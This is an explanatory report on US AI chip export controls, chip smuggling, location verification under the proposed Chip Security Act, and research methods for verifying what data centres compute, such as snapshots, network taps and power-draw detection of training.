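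*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months. The defence bill would also give Congress more power to review advanced chip exports and require the Commerce Department to license remote access, according to *美国防法案拟禁英伟达Blackwell芯片出口18个月* (CFi.CN, 2026). Congress had not passed the bill as of 9 December, but a vote was possible that week. *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026) described support from both parties.

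The ban would make little immediate difference to sales, because Blackwell chips for China already face a presumption of denial. It would mainly limit the president's discretion. The administration opened H200 sales by changing a BIS rule, and the change took effect on the day of publication without public consultation. The administration could not lift a ban set by Congress in the same way.

### The compute gap between the United States and China

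According to Epoch AI's November 2026 estimate, Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's national figures show that only about a tenth of the compute delivered since 2022 went to China. But Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, so they can use more compute than is located in China.

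Export controls are probably part of the reason China has less AI computing capacity than the United States. Epoch AI notes that China has abundant energy, but that Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia and that Huawei's best chips use more electricity for the same work. Huawei might have made more and better chips if US controls had not cut it off from TSMC. But American companies have also invested enormous sums in data centres, and no one can know how much China would have built without the controls.

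The H200 decision gives a rough idea of how much a licence can matter. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the January terms would let China buy just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. China's one-tenth share of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide by the end of 2025 would be about 2 million. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so a million of them would have increased China's total by about half.

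Actual sales were far smaller. At $34,000 each, the H100's release price, $2.4 billion buys about 70,000 chips.

### Lost sales and Chinese chipmaking

Nvidia's revenue forecasts now include no licensed Hopper sales to China. At the third-quarter rate, those sales would have brought in nearly $10 billion a year. American controls do not explain the whole loss, since Nvidia stopped selling while it could still apply for licences, and Beijing had also held sales down. James reports that each Chinese company had to keep most of its US-licensed allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland.

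Jensen Huang of Nvidia has long argued that the United States should compete for Chinese customers. In April 2026 he said that giving up the market would be "a disservice to our country", as quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The commercial argument is that Chinese developers who build on Nvidia's chips and software will keep buying them, and that those who are cut off will fund a competitor's growth.

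Some evidence supports the second half of this argument. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, Beijing used earlier controls to justify large investments in the chip designers Biren and Moore Threads. The evidence for the first half is weaker. Tang and Tran found that H200 sales did not appear to be changing China's push to make its own chips. Beijing reportedly told companies to avoid foreign chips unless strictly necessary, and made some import approvals conditional on also buying Chinese ones. In August, James described domestic chips as already taking over the Chinese market.

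Export controls may also have changed what Chinese AI developers work on. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) attributes the low cost of the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models to better memory management and the use of synthetic data (training data that other models generate). A developer with unlimited chips would have less reason to work on such savings. DeepSeek has also published its models' weights, so anyone can use them, including a hospital with a small budget or a criminal group.

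When congressional leaders moved in July to put the three chip bills into the defence bill, China's government called the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

### Countries that want their own chips

The November 2026 rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. These countries are not its main target, but BIS fears that buyers there will pass the chips on to China. Morrison Foerster notes an exemption for qualifying buyers with headquarters or a parent company in the United States, provided the exporter reports the transaction.

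The licence exemption gives American cloud providers an advantage over local companies. Suppose a group of Brazilian hospitals wants an AI system to read scans. If it rents from an American company's data centre in São Paulo, that company may be able to import the chips without a licence. If the hospitals buy the chips themselves, perhaps to keep patient records under their own control, their supplier needs a licence, which may delay the project. The exemption reduces the risk of diversion, but it makes an essential service more dependent on a foreign provider.

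Changes in US policy make these decisions harder. A data centre takes years to plan, and the United States announced, abandoned and formally withdrew a worldwide licensing system in under two years. Chatham House argues that these changes leave allies such as the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan unable to plan with confidence, and that other countries should be careful about relying on AI systems they do not control. It sees the growth of "sovereign AI" projects, in which countries build their own computing capacity, as a response.

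CSIS warns that buyers may turn to suppliers they consider more neutral. It compares AI chips to the F-35 fighter jet, which Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying, partly over concerns about American control through the aircraft's software. The comparison is suggestive, but a country that turns down American AI chips has few alternatives while China has so few to export.

### Whether controls buy time or speed up substitution

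Supporters of the controls argue that they delay China's AI development. China cannot quickly replace TSMC's factories or ASML's machines, so its developers have less compute than they would with free access to American chips. Tang and Tran found that H200 sales helped Chinese developers make up a shortage, which supports this argument because it implies that a refusal would have left them short. For infrastructure operators, the value of a delay depends on how they use it. A water company that replaces its vulnerable control systems within two years benefits from a two-year delay in a rival country's attack tools, but a company that does nothing will be just as exposed when the delay ends.

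Chatham House replies that chips are no longer a lasting chokepoint. Smuggling weakens export controls, better algorithms reduce the compute a developer needs, and much of AI's value comes from smaller models that many people use. Its main example is DeepSeek, which released a highly competitive model and charged far less than its American rivals.

DeepSeek's success is limited evidence against export controls. According to CSIS, the company used a mixture of chips bought before the ban, legal imports and smuggled hardware, so its success does not show what it could have done without American chips. American developers can also adopt more efficient algorithms and run them on more compute. Chatham House accepts that controls limit Chinese companies' computing resources, and would keep the controls alongside compute thresholds, cloud identity checks and limits on inference access.

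Tang and Tran are more concerned about substitution. They argue that each additional condition on American chips gives China another reason to rely on its own, which shortens the period in which the United States has leverage. Their own account of the H200 complicates this argument, because if Beijing pursues self-sufficiency even when Washington is willing to sell, a new restriction may add little to that policy. Earlier restrictions may still have helped create the policy, and relaxing the rules now would not necessarily reverse it.

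Better information about Chinese factories would help settle the dispute. If Huawei and its competitors already sell every chip they can make, a ban on H200s cannot raise their output much in the short run, because manufacturing capacity limits it. If they have unsold chips or idle production lines, imported American chips would take orders from them, and a ban would speed up the switch to Chinese chips. The H200 sales could have tested this, but Beijing restricted them and they lasted only a few months.

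The most useful figure to track over several years would be China's share of new AI compute, including what its companies rent abroad. If the share stayed low, that would support the view that controls delay China's AI development. If it rose and consisted mostly of Chinese chips, that would support the view that controls push China to replace foreign chips with its own, particularly if Chinese production grew fastest after new restrictions.

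It would still be unclear whether less compute makes China's AI less dangerous to infrastructure operators. Researchers could test this by giving Chinese and American models the same tasks, such as finding flaws in power grid software, and checking whether the difference in results grows with the difference in compute.

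## Checking where chips are

An export licence names a buyer and a destination, but BIS has no routine way to learn whether a chip is still there a year later. Location verification means checking that a chip is where its owner says it is. Supporters want it mainly to catch smuggling into China, but infrastructure operators could use it too. For example, a hospital could check that its cloud provider processes patient records on chips in the country it promised, although the check would not show where copies of the records had gone.

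### The scale of smuggling

Smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, according to an estimate that Tavenner cites in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026). That would be enough for one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. At the H100's release price, the chips would cost about $15 billion, more than six times Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales to China in its third quarter.

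The true figure could be very different. Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, told Tavenner that indictments and press investigations have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, which together set a minimum. Researchers at Epoch AI and the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, have built statistical models of the total, but nobody knows what share of smuggling goes undetected. Suppose the known schemes involved 50,000 chips. The total would be 100,000 if half of all smuggling stays hidden, and 500,000 if 90% does.

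Some known cases of chip smuggling are large. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 chips, worth $300 million, went to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

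Smuggling is hard to detect partly because factories outside the United States make most of the AI chips sold abroad, which gives American law enforcement fewer chances to notice or stop a diversion. A chip may change hands several times, from a server manufacturer to a distributor to a reseller, before it reaches its user. BIS looks for diversion in trade data, intelligence reports, tips from industry and visits to foreign buyers. US authorities have also hidden tracking devices in some shipments, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A tracker can follow a crate in transit, but it is of little use if the buyer unpacks the chips and resells them months later.

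### How a ping check works

The leading proposal is ping-based location verification, which uses the time a signal takes to reach a chip and return. It has four steps:

1. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result.
3. The server checks the signature, which shows which chip replied. Because the number is new each time, nobody can reuse an old reply.
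4. The server measures the delay and calculates the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The calculation is simple, because no signal travels faster than light:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond. If a chip's reply arrives 10 milliseconds after a server sends a request, the signal has covered at most 3,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 km of the server. Light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of that speed, which reduces the limit to about 1,000 km if the whole connection runs through fibre. Shenzhen is roughly 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip there would take at least 17 milliseconds to reply to a server in Singapore, or 26 through fibre. A chip that replies to that server in 10 milliseconds therefore cannot be in Shenzhen.

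Network congestion and the time the chip spends signing can only lengthen the delay, so they can make a chip seem farther away than it is but not nearer. A slow reply is therefore inconclusive, and the server can repeat the test and keep the fastest result.

The result only places the chip within a circle around the server, so a chip within 1,500 km of Singapore might be in Kuala Lumpur or Jakarta. A second server elsewhere would narrow the area, since the chip must lie inside both circles. For export controls, it is usually enough to show that a chip is not in China, but this is harder near the border. Hanoi is less than 200 km from China, so a server there would need a reply within roughly a millisecond, including the time taken to sign it.

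Satellite positioning is more precise than checks using signal delay, but GPS signals are too weak to get through data-centre walls and are easy to fake, according to Transformer. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, concluded in *Location Verification for AI Chips* that signal-delay checks would be difficult to falsify and precise enough for export enforcement.

Pings may also be cheap. IAPS estimated that a software-only version would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer reports a higher IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each. That comes to $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which is still tiny compared with the value of the chips. Using existing cloud servers might reduce this cost, since a demonstration on H100s used Google's cloud servers.

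### Comparing pings with inspections

Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared the options in *Tracking AI Chips*, a CSET report published in October 2026. They considered five kinds of method:

- inspectors visit the chips;
- the owner mails chips to an inspector;
- the owner shows the chips on video;
- inventory software keeps track of them;
- geolocation finds them by GPS, by the networks they connect to, or by pings.

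The researchers judged each method on whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The other methods fell short on security, and some also on accuracy or verifiability. The researchers recommend that BIS initially accept any method that meets the criteria.

They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating what the two successful methods would cost and how many diverted chips each would detect. Inspections did not detect more chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. One likely reason is that covering more chips adds little to the cost of running a ping system, while every inspection requires someone to travel. The consistency suggests that the result does not depend on a particular guess about prices or smuggling rates. However, a simulation cannot show how often real smugglers would defeat a ping system.

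CSET concludes that the best system would probably combine pings with a few inspections. Feldgoise told Tavenner that pings have "serious limitations" and that inspections are especially useful for following up on a suspicion. Location checks would raise smugglers' costs, but Feldgoise thinks no one can know how much smuggling the checks would deter.

Most of the benefit would come from leads for investigators. Some leads would be false, because chips also stop replying when they break or are switched off. If a million exported chips were checked weekly and 1% did not reply for innocent reasons, BIS would have 10,000 missing replies to explain. It might concentrate on cases where hundreds of chips from the same buyer stopped replying at the same time.

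A location check also cannot show who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The chips INF Tech rented in Indonesia would have passed a ping test because they were where they were supposed to be. Finding out who is using rented chips requires identity checks on the customers.

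### Stolen keys and chip fingerprints

A ping check identifies a chip by its secret key, so anyone who obtains the key can impersonate the chip. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, a paper by Tee and Happel for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, warns that adversaries with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its key. The server could then record the chip as being in Singapore when it is somewhere else.

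Key extraction is a serious weakness because smugglers have physical access to the chips. Pings can still help if every chip has its own key, because a smuggler would have to extract thousands of keys to hide a large shipment, which takes skill and money. Pings might therefore stop careless or small-time smugglers but miss a well-funded state programme.

Tee and Happel propose identifying GPUs (graphics processing units, the kind of AI chip that Nvidia makes) by a hardware fingerprint instead of a stored key. The fingerprint is a pattern in how a chip behaves. Manufacturing makes every chip slightly different, and these differences may be measurable. A fingerprint should be harder to copy than a key stored on the chip.

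One method re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests. This is promising, but small tests cannot rule out an error rate that would matter in practice. If a method makes no mistakes in 100 trials, we can be 95% confident only that its true error rate is below about 3%. At that rate, a weekly check of 100,000 chips would misidentify 3,000 each time. The method would need tests on many thousands of chips of the same model, including old and hot ones, and against people trying to fool it.

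### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a matching bill in the House. The bills would require location checks on advanced AI chips sent abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the House version 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*.

In June one of its sponsors offered a version for the annual defence bill: Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. The details below come from that version, which negotiators may since have changed. The mechanisms it allows include:

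- regular on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination;
- regular confirmations that all chips are accounted for, from an American company that keeps secure control of them or from another organisation the Commerce Secretary considers reliable;
- pings from a trusted server.

The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* supports the act and says it lets companies choose their method. Under the June text, companies have less choice because the Secretary may require different mechanisms for different regions and companies.

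The table gives the deadlines, with dates that assume the president signs the law on 31 December 2026.

| Step | Deadline | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce recommends mechanisms to Congress | 210 days after enactment | July 2027 |
| Commerce proposes regulations | 270 days | September 2027 |
| Final rule; exported chips must have a mechanism | One year | December 2027 |
| Commerce assesses possible improvements | Two years | December 2028 |
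| Commerce may require the improvements | Two years after the assessment | December 2030 |

The original bill allowed only 180 days for the first mechanisms. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) argues that the longer deadlines are far too slow given the pace of AI, and urges Commerce to finish early. A faster start may be possible. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate that a ping system could take as little as six months, and Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes several checks that could be in place in about a year.

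The June text states that it does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch (a way to disable a chip remotely) or a geofence (a way to stop a chip from working outside an approved area). It also does not direct Commerce to require location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. Ping checks would therefore have to run through updates to the chips' software or firmware, the basic software built into a device.

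The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the law, says in *The Chip Security Act* that the act "explicitly forbids" kill switches, backdoors and spyware. That overstates the June text on kill switches. A law that does not direct an agency to do something does not necessarily ban it, and the same passage leaves the department's other enforcement powers intact. Still, a future government that wanted kill switches would need authority from outside the act.

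Commerce could also keep a record of every exported chip's location and user. Rehman wants to make this compulsory because the records could later help verify an international treaty. The Secretary could waive the act's requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness, but would first have to find that other export powers were inadequate and give Congress 30 days' notice.

The House passed its defence bill on 22 July (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the defence bill for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). The negotiated text includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). Congress had not passed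 this text by 9 December, so the tracking requirements were not yet law.

### The argument over feasibility

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, has opposed the act since 2025. That July it joined other industry groups in a letter that called the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a full technical review before Congress legislated. In March 2026 it described the requirements as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

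Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, says Nvidia was more positive in private. In an interview with MIT Technology Review, summarised in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), he said Nvidia's representatives reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", but never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation.

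Foster's account is one side's memory of a private conversation, but other evidence supports it. In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres, and confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in. The H100 demonstration also shows that the basic method works. Neither shows whether a determined smuggler could evade the checks, so the industry's word "untested" is fairer than "infeasible".

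Cost is a weaker objection, at least for the government. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that BIS would need ten more staff, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. The office also expected the bill's new requirements for companies that need no licence to cost less than $214 million a year. That figure excludes what licence holders would spend on location checks, because conditions on an export licence do not legally count as a new mandate. The full cost to industry is therefore uncertain.

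Nvidia seems to worry most about losing foreign customers' trust. After lawmakers proposed tracking chips, Chinese authorities questioned the security of Nvidia's chips, and the company responded that its chips contained no kill switches or backdoors. Transformer describes the fear that customers who dislike American tracking will turn to Huawei. CSIS questions whether checks built into chips can replace well-resourced enforcement bodies.

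Supporters reply that a ping reveals only an approximate location and nothing about the data on a chip. The CAIS Action Fund argues that location checks would let BIS approve more exports, because it could rely less on refusing sales to whole countries. Under the June text, Commerce is asked to recommend more flexible export rules for chips with security mechanisms, which gives this argument some support. The group of Brazilian hospitals that wants its own chips might then get a licence more easily if it accepted location checks.

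Customers have some reason to fear that location checks will lead to stronger controls. Foster plans a stricter bill next year that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, with a check before the chip could connect. A hospital that accepted location checks in 2027 could need continuing permission to run its chips a few years later.

### Isolated sites and on-site inspections

A ping needs a network connection between the chip and the server. Infrastructure operators often keep critical control systems off outside networks so that attackers cannot reach them over the internet. Connecting such a system for a location check would weaken that protection. If it stays disconnected, its chips cannot respond to pings, and BIS cannot tell them from smuggled ones.

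An inspection avoids the problem because the inspector goes to the chips and doesn't need to measure a delay. The inspector can compare serial numbers with export records, or use a portable device to have each chip sign a random number. An operator may reasonably refuse to connect an outsider's device to a live control system, in which case the inspector might have to rely on serial numbers or a test during maintenance.

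Inspectors don't need to examine every chip at a large site. If 5% of the chips are missing, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only 1% are missing, the sample must be about 300 for the same chance. This works only if the inspector picks the chips from the export records, because the owner would leave out the missing ones.

The June text calls for "periodic" audits. Rehman argues that inspections must be random or at very short notice, because an operator who knows the date can prepare. Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but the practical point is sound. Surprise inspections are harder at a power station or a water works, where visitors may need security clearance and an escort. One compromise would be to clear a small group of inspectors in advance and let them choose the day.

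Even surprise inspections leave long gaps between checks. An inspector who comes once a year may not discover that a chip has been diverted until months later, whereas a server can ping the chip every day. The risk is smaller for a chip that runs a grid control room around the clock, because staff would notice if it disappeared.

The June text would not apply to chips inside the United States, so an American utility would face no new checks. A power company in Malaysia that bought American chips might face them, and could object to foreign inspectors entering its control centre. The Commerce Department could instead accept confirmations from a local auditor it judged reliable. The department would also have to protect any records it kept of the locations of isolated control sites.

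With only ten extra staff, BIS could not send its own people to every isolated site, but it could start with orders that look too large for their stated use. A water company that buys 16 H100s, worth about half a million dollars, for an isolated control system has a plausible use for them. An order for 2,000 from the same company should prompt a visit.

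## Checking what a data centre is running

A regulator that can locate every chip still doesn't know what the chips are doing. Most proposals for finding out begin with a workload declaration, in which a data-centre operator lists the jobs its chips have run. A verifier then checks the list. Under the threshold laws, developers report on particular models, whereas a declaration would cover everything a site's chips did.

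*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes several possible problems with a declaration. The operator might describe a job falsely, or honestly describe a job that breaks the rules. It might also leave out work done on known chips, or an entire data centre. Detecting these omissions requires different methods. An operator who wants to cheat will choose whichever violation the verifier is worst at catching, so one weak check undermines the rest.

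Baker and colleagues would limit declarations to work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months. These declarations would still contain developers' most valuable secrets, including model weights, training data and code. Much of the difficulty is in letting a verifier check this material without letting them take it.

### Accounting for chip-hours

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes "compute accounting", a way to check for forbidden training runs without confirming every job. The operator records what its chips did, and the verifier confirms as much of the record as possible. The operator then shows that the unconfirmed chip-hours are too few for such a run.

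A site with 20,000 H100s supplies 14.4 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If a verifier confirms 95% of them, the remaining 720,000 provide about 10²⁴ FLOP at 40% utilisation. At that rate, the operator would need ten months to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and eight years to reach the American threshold of 10²⁶. At a site with 500,000 H100s, the unconfirmed 5% would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about four months. A verifier therefore needs to confirm a larger share of the work at larger sites.

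### Snapshots and random inspections

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to confirm afterwards what chips were used for. During training, each chip holds part of the model's weights in its memory. At random moments, the chip's firmware would pause its work and save a copy of those weights to the operator's storage. It would also record a hash, a short code calculated from the copy. Any change to the copy would change the hash, so the operator could not substitute a different file later.

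An inspector later picks chips at random, confirms their serial numbers, looks for signs of tampering and reads the hashes. For each hash, the operator must produce a training transcript, a record of the data, settings and intermediate versions of the model that led to the snapshot. The transcript shows how much compute the run used. Chips can store their hashes until an inspector arrives, so the scheme could also work at isolated sites that pings cannot reach.

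Inspectors need to find only one chip that took part in a forbidden run. If m of an operator's N chips took part and an inspector examines n of them, then:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − m/N)ⁿ

The same formula applies to a search for missing chips. If 1% of the chips took part in the run, the chance that none of 300 inspected chips did is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the chance of catching the run is about 95%.

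The formula assumes that every chip in the run holds a snapshot. Shavit's calculations use an average of one snapshot per chip every ten days, to avoid slowing the training. After 30 days of training, each chip has a 95% chance of holding at least one snapshot, and 300 inspections would detect the run 94% of the time. Finishing the same run in three days would not help a developer avoid detection, because it would take ten times as many chips. Only 26% of them would hold a snapshot, but the same 300 inspections would almost certainly detect the run.

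Shavit estimated how many inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a training run that a developer spread over a year, within 30 days of the run's end.

| Size of training run | Inspections a year, 100,000 H100s | Inspections a year, 10 million H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP (just under the EU threshold) | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP (just over the American ones) | 60 | 6,020 |

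Large runs are much easier to catch because they involve more chips. Shavit calculated that about 232 inspectors could watch for runs of 10²⁵ FLOP worldwide if each checked 1,000 chips a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021. But he assumed a world stock of chips equal to 30 million H100s. Sales have probably exceeded that, and the number of inspectors must grow with the stock.

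Many chips already in use lack the security features the scheme needs. The firmware also cannot reliably distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so Shavit would exempt some chips at first. A snapshot proves a violation only if the chip saved it after the run had passed the legal limit, so Shavit's guarantee covers only runs at least twice as large as that limit. A verifier could compensate by setting its own limit at half the legal one.

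### Re-running part of the work

A dishonest operator could supply a false transcript. The verifier could test it by repeating the whole training run, but that would take as much computation as the original. Shavit therefore suggests repeating randomly chosen segments. The verifier starts from one saved version of the model, trains it on the recorded data and checks that the result is close to the next saved version.

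The sampling formula applies here too. If 5% of segments are false and re-running a false one always exposes it, checking 59 random segments gives a 95% chance of catching at least one. For a transcript with 1,000 segments, this takes about 6% of the original compute. Dividing the same run into 10,000 segments reduces this to 0.6%, but the operator must store ten times as many versions of the model, each of which may take up terabytes.

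Re-running does not yet expose every false segment. Even an honest run never repeats exactly, because machines differ slightly, so the verifier has to allow some margin. Researchers have already fooled published versions of the test, and Shavit describes a secure and efficient method as an open problem. However, the operator must commit to a transcript before learning which tests the verifier will use, which gives the verifier one advantage.

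The two sides also need somewhere to re-run the computations. Shavit, like Baker and colleagues, proposes a "trusted cluster", a small group of chips that both sides help to guard. The verifier would supply and secure the machines, and the operator would control what information leaves the room, perhaps allowing only a pass or a fail. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing "a tall order", particularly between rival states.

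Re-running declared work can confirm that it took place, but the chips may also have done other work. To find undeclared work on known chips, the verifier needs to measure what the data centre is doing.

### Tapping the network

A network tap is a device that copies some of the data passing between chips, servers or racks. Baker and colleagues suggest recording a random sample and comparing it with the traffic that the declared work should produce.

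Training and inference produce very different network traffic. When many chips train a model together, they must keep exchanging corrections to its weights. For a model with 100 billion parameters, one full set of corrections at 16-bit precision is 200 gigabytes, whereas a 500-token chatbot answer is about 2 kilobytes of text. Scher and Thiergart would use this difference to prevent training as well as detect it. A group of 128 chips could have fast links to one another but only a slow link to the rest of the site, fast enough to send out answers but too slow for training corrections. However, developers are getting better at training across slow connections, which would weaken this limit.

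Taps between servers or racks could fit into existing data centres but would miss the traffic inside each server. Tapping every link between chips would mean redesigning proprietary parts, some of which manufacturers package with the chips. The verifier also needs either unencrypted traffic or a decryption key, and both make the data easier to steal.

A tap could itself be used for spying. Baker and colleagues recommend simple, published designs that both sides inspect, along with physical limits on how much data a tap can send out. These precautions would be demanding, since full coverage might require millions of devices, one for each chip.

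### Why training has a power rhythm

Electrical measurements give a verifier less information than network traffic does, but they are easier to collect. They are useful because large training runs draw power in a regular rhythm.

Thousands of chips share the work of training a large model, which proceeds in steps. In each step the chips process a batch of data and calculate corrections to the weights, which takes a lot of power. They then exchange the corrections, and their power draw falls by about 30% while they wait for data. No chip can begin the next step until the slowest has finished, so the chips' power draw rises and falls in unison, about once a second. If the chips draw 100 megawatts at their peak, the site's demand could swing by about 30 megawatts each time, which is why grid operators also study the pattern.

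Inference's power draw fluctuates irregularly because users send requests at different times and the system keeps adding new requests and removing finished ones.

A single chip shows the rhythm only faintly because it doesn't have to wait for other chips. Another telltale sign is a brief dip in power when the chip updates the model's weights, because it spends most of that time moving data in and out of memory.

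### Measuring one chip

Heim and colleagues left open whether basic hardware data could reveal training that a customer had disguised. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested this in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, using nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, including power draw, temperature and memory use, recorded once a second. Their data came from 1,404 runs on nine chip models, including 421 runs of disguised training.

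The software classified 98.2% of the samples correctly, but it wrongly flagged about 3% of the non-training samples as training. At that rate, if 10,000 chips were all running inference, it would wrongly flag about 300 at any moment. A provider would therefore need to look for many related chips that stayed flagged.

Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds inventing new disguises and improving the software in response. They designed the hardest disguises with full knowledge of an earlier version of the software. Detection of these fell to between 43% and 87% when the software had no examples of the disguise being tested. The software caught at least 99.6% of disguised training spread over several chips. That is encouraging because frontier training always uses many chips, but the largest group in the tests had eight.

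The readings come from the chip through software that the machine's owner controls. This is acceptable when a cloud provider checks a customer, because the provider controls the machine. But when a regulator checks the provider, the provider might falsify the readings, and preventing this would require tamper-resistant chips.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work, covering 17 AI models and 25 kinds of non-AI computing. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for AI models that were new to it.

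They also made 680 recordings of training under four disguises. When they tested the software on a disguise it had no examples of, it caught at least 99% of the training for three of the four. For the fourth it caught between 48% and 88%. An extra rule that checked for the dip during weight updates raised this to at least 98%, but Gargiulo and Kulp added the rule to deal with that disguise, so the result is weak evidence of how well the rule would work on a new disguise.

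All four disguises reduced training speed, by between 28% and 69% depending on the disguise and the model. With the same reductions, a frontier run that would normally take 98 days would take between about 136 and 320 days. A government with spare chips might accept that delay, even if a developer racing its competitors would not.

### Measuring a whole site

A regulator could more easily install one meter where power enters a data centre than a probe on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulates such a meter. In the simulation, one large job used 90% of the site's peak AI power and smaller training jobs used the rest. The task was to tell from the meter's readings whether the large job was training or inference.

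The rhythm of a real training run drifts as chips heat up or slow down, so a test for one fixed frequency soon stops detecting it. Kimpson and colleagues used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a signal as its frequency changes. When the operator did not try to hide the activity, the method detected at least 96% of training in five-minute recordings, with false alarms in 1% of recordings without large-scale training. It needed only two meter readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

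They then tested eight kinds of disguise at 46 settings in total, and the method still caught at least 95% of training in 43 of them. The most effective disguise they found, a variant they tried afterwards, hid training in 73% of the recordings. But a training run lasts much longer than a five-minute recording, so a verifier can combine evidence from several recordings. The method caught 44% of these disguised runs within an hour and 87% within a day.

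That disguise did not slow the chips down, but the model learned less from the same amount of computation. In an experiment on a small model (30 million parameters), the operator needed 93% more compute to reach the same result, or 81% more after careful tuning. A less effective disguise required 267% more. No one has measured how much more compute a frontier model would need.

Kimpson and colleagues aimed for a false alarm rate of 0.1% in the day-long test. At that rate, a verifier running a new test every day at each of 60 large sites would expect a false alarm about every 17 days, few enough for an international inspectorate to investigate.

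The result depends on how realistic the simulation is. The training part uses published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues built the inference part themselves and had no recordings from a real site to compare it with. Grid operators prefer steady demand, so a data centre might lawfully install a battery to smooth its power draw, which could also flatten the rhythm. The verifier might then need a meter between the battery and the chips.

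### How much work a power meter can miss

Rhythm can show that a site is training a model, but not how much compute the run has used. Detecting training is enough if the operator has promised to run only inference. If the rules allow training below a compute threshold, the verifier also needs to measure the compute used.

The same total energy reading could correspond to very different amounts of computing, because some calculations use far more energy per operation than others. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested Nvidia's A100, the generation before the H100, and found that the energy needed for one operation varied about 25-fold across the calculations they tried. They showed that an operator could hide work equal to at least 41% of the chip's capacity without using more energy than an honest run might.

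They also calculated an upper limit on hidden work. This limit falls as the verifier learns more, and each row of the table adds to the information in the rows above it.

| What the verifier knows, besides total energy | Upper limit on hidden work, as a share of the chip's capacity |
|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 116% |
| How much energy the declared work takes, from re-running it under the same conditions | 34% |
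| That any hidden work resembles the ordinary AI calculations they measured | 7.1% |
| That the chip was warm and in use throughout | 5.9% |

The first figure is above 100% because capacity here means the chip's maximum speed in the declared number format, and the chip runs faster with shorter formats.

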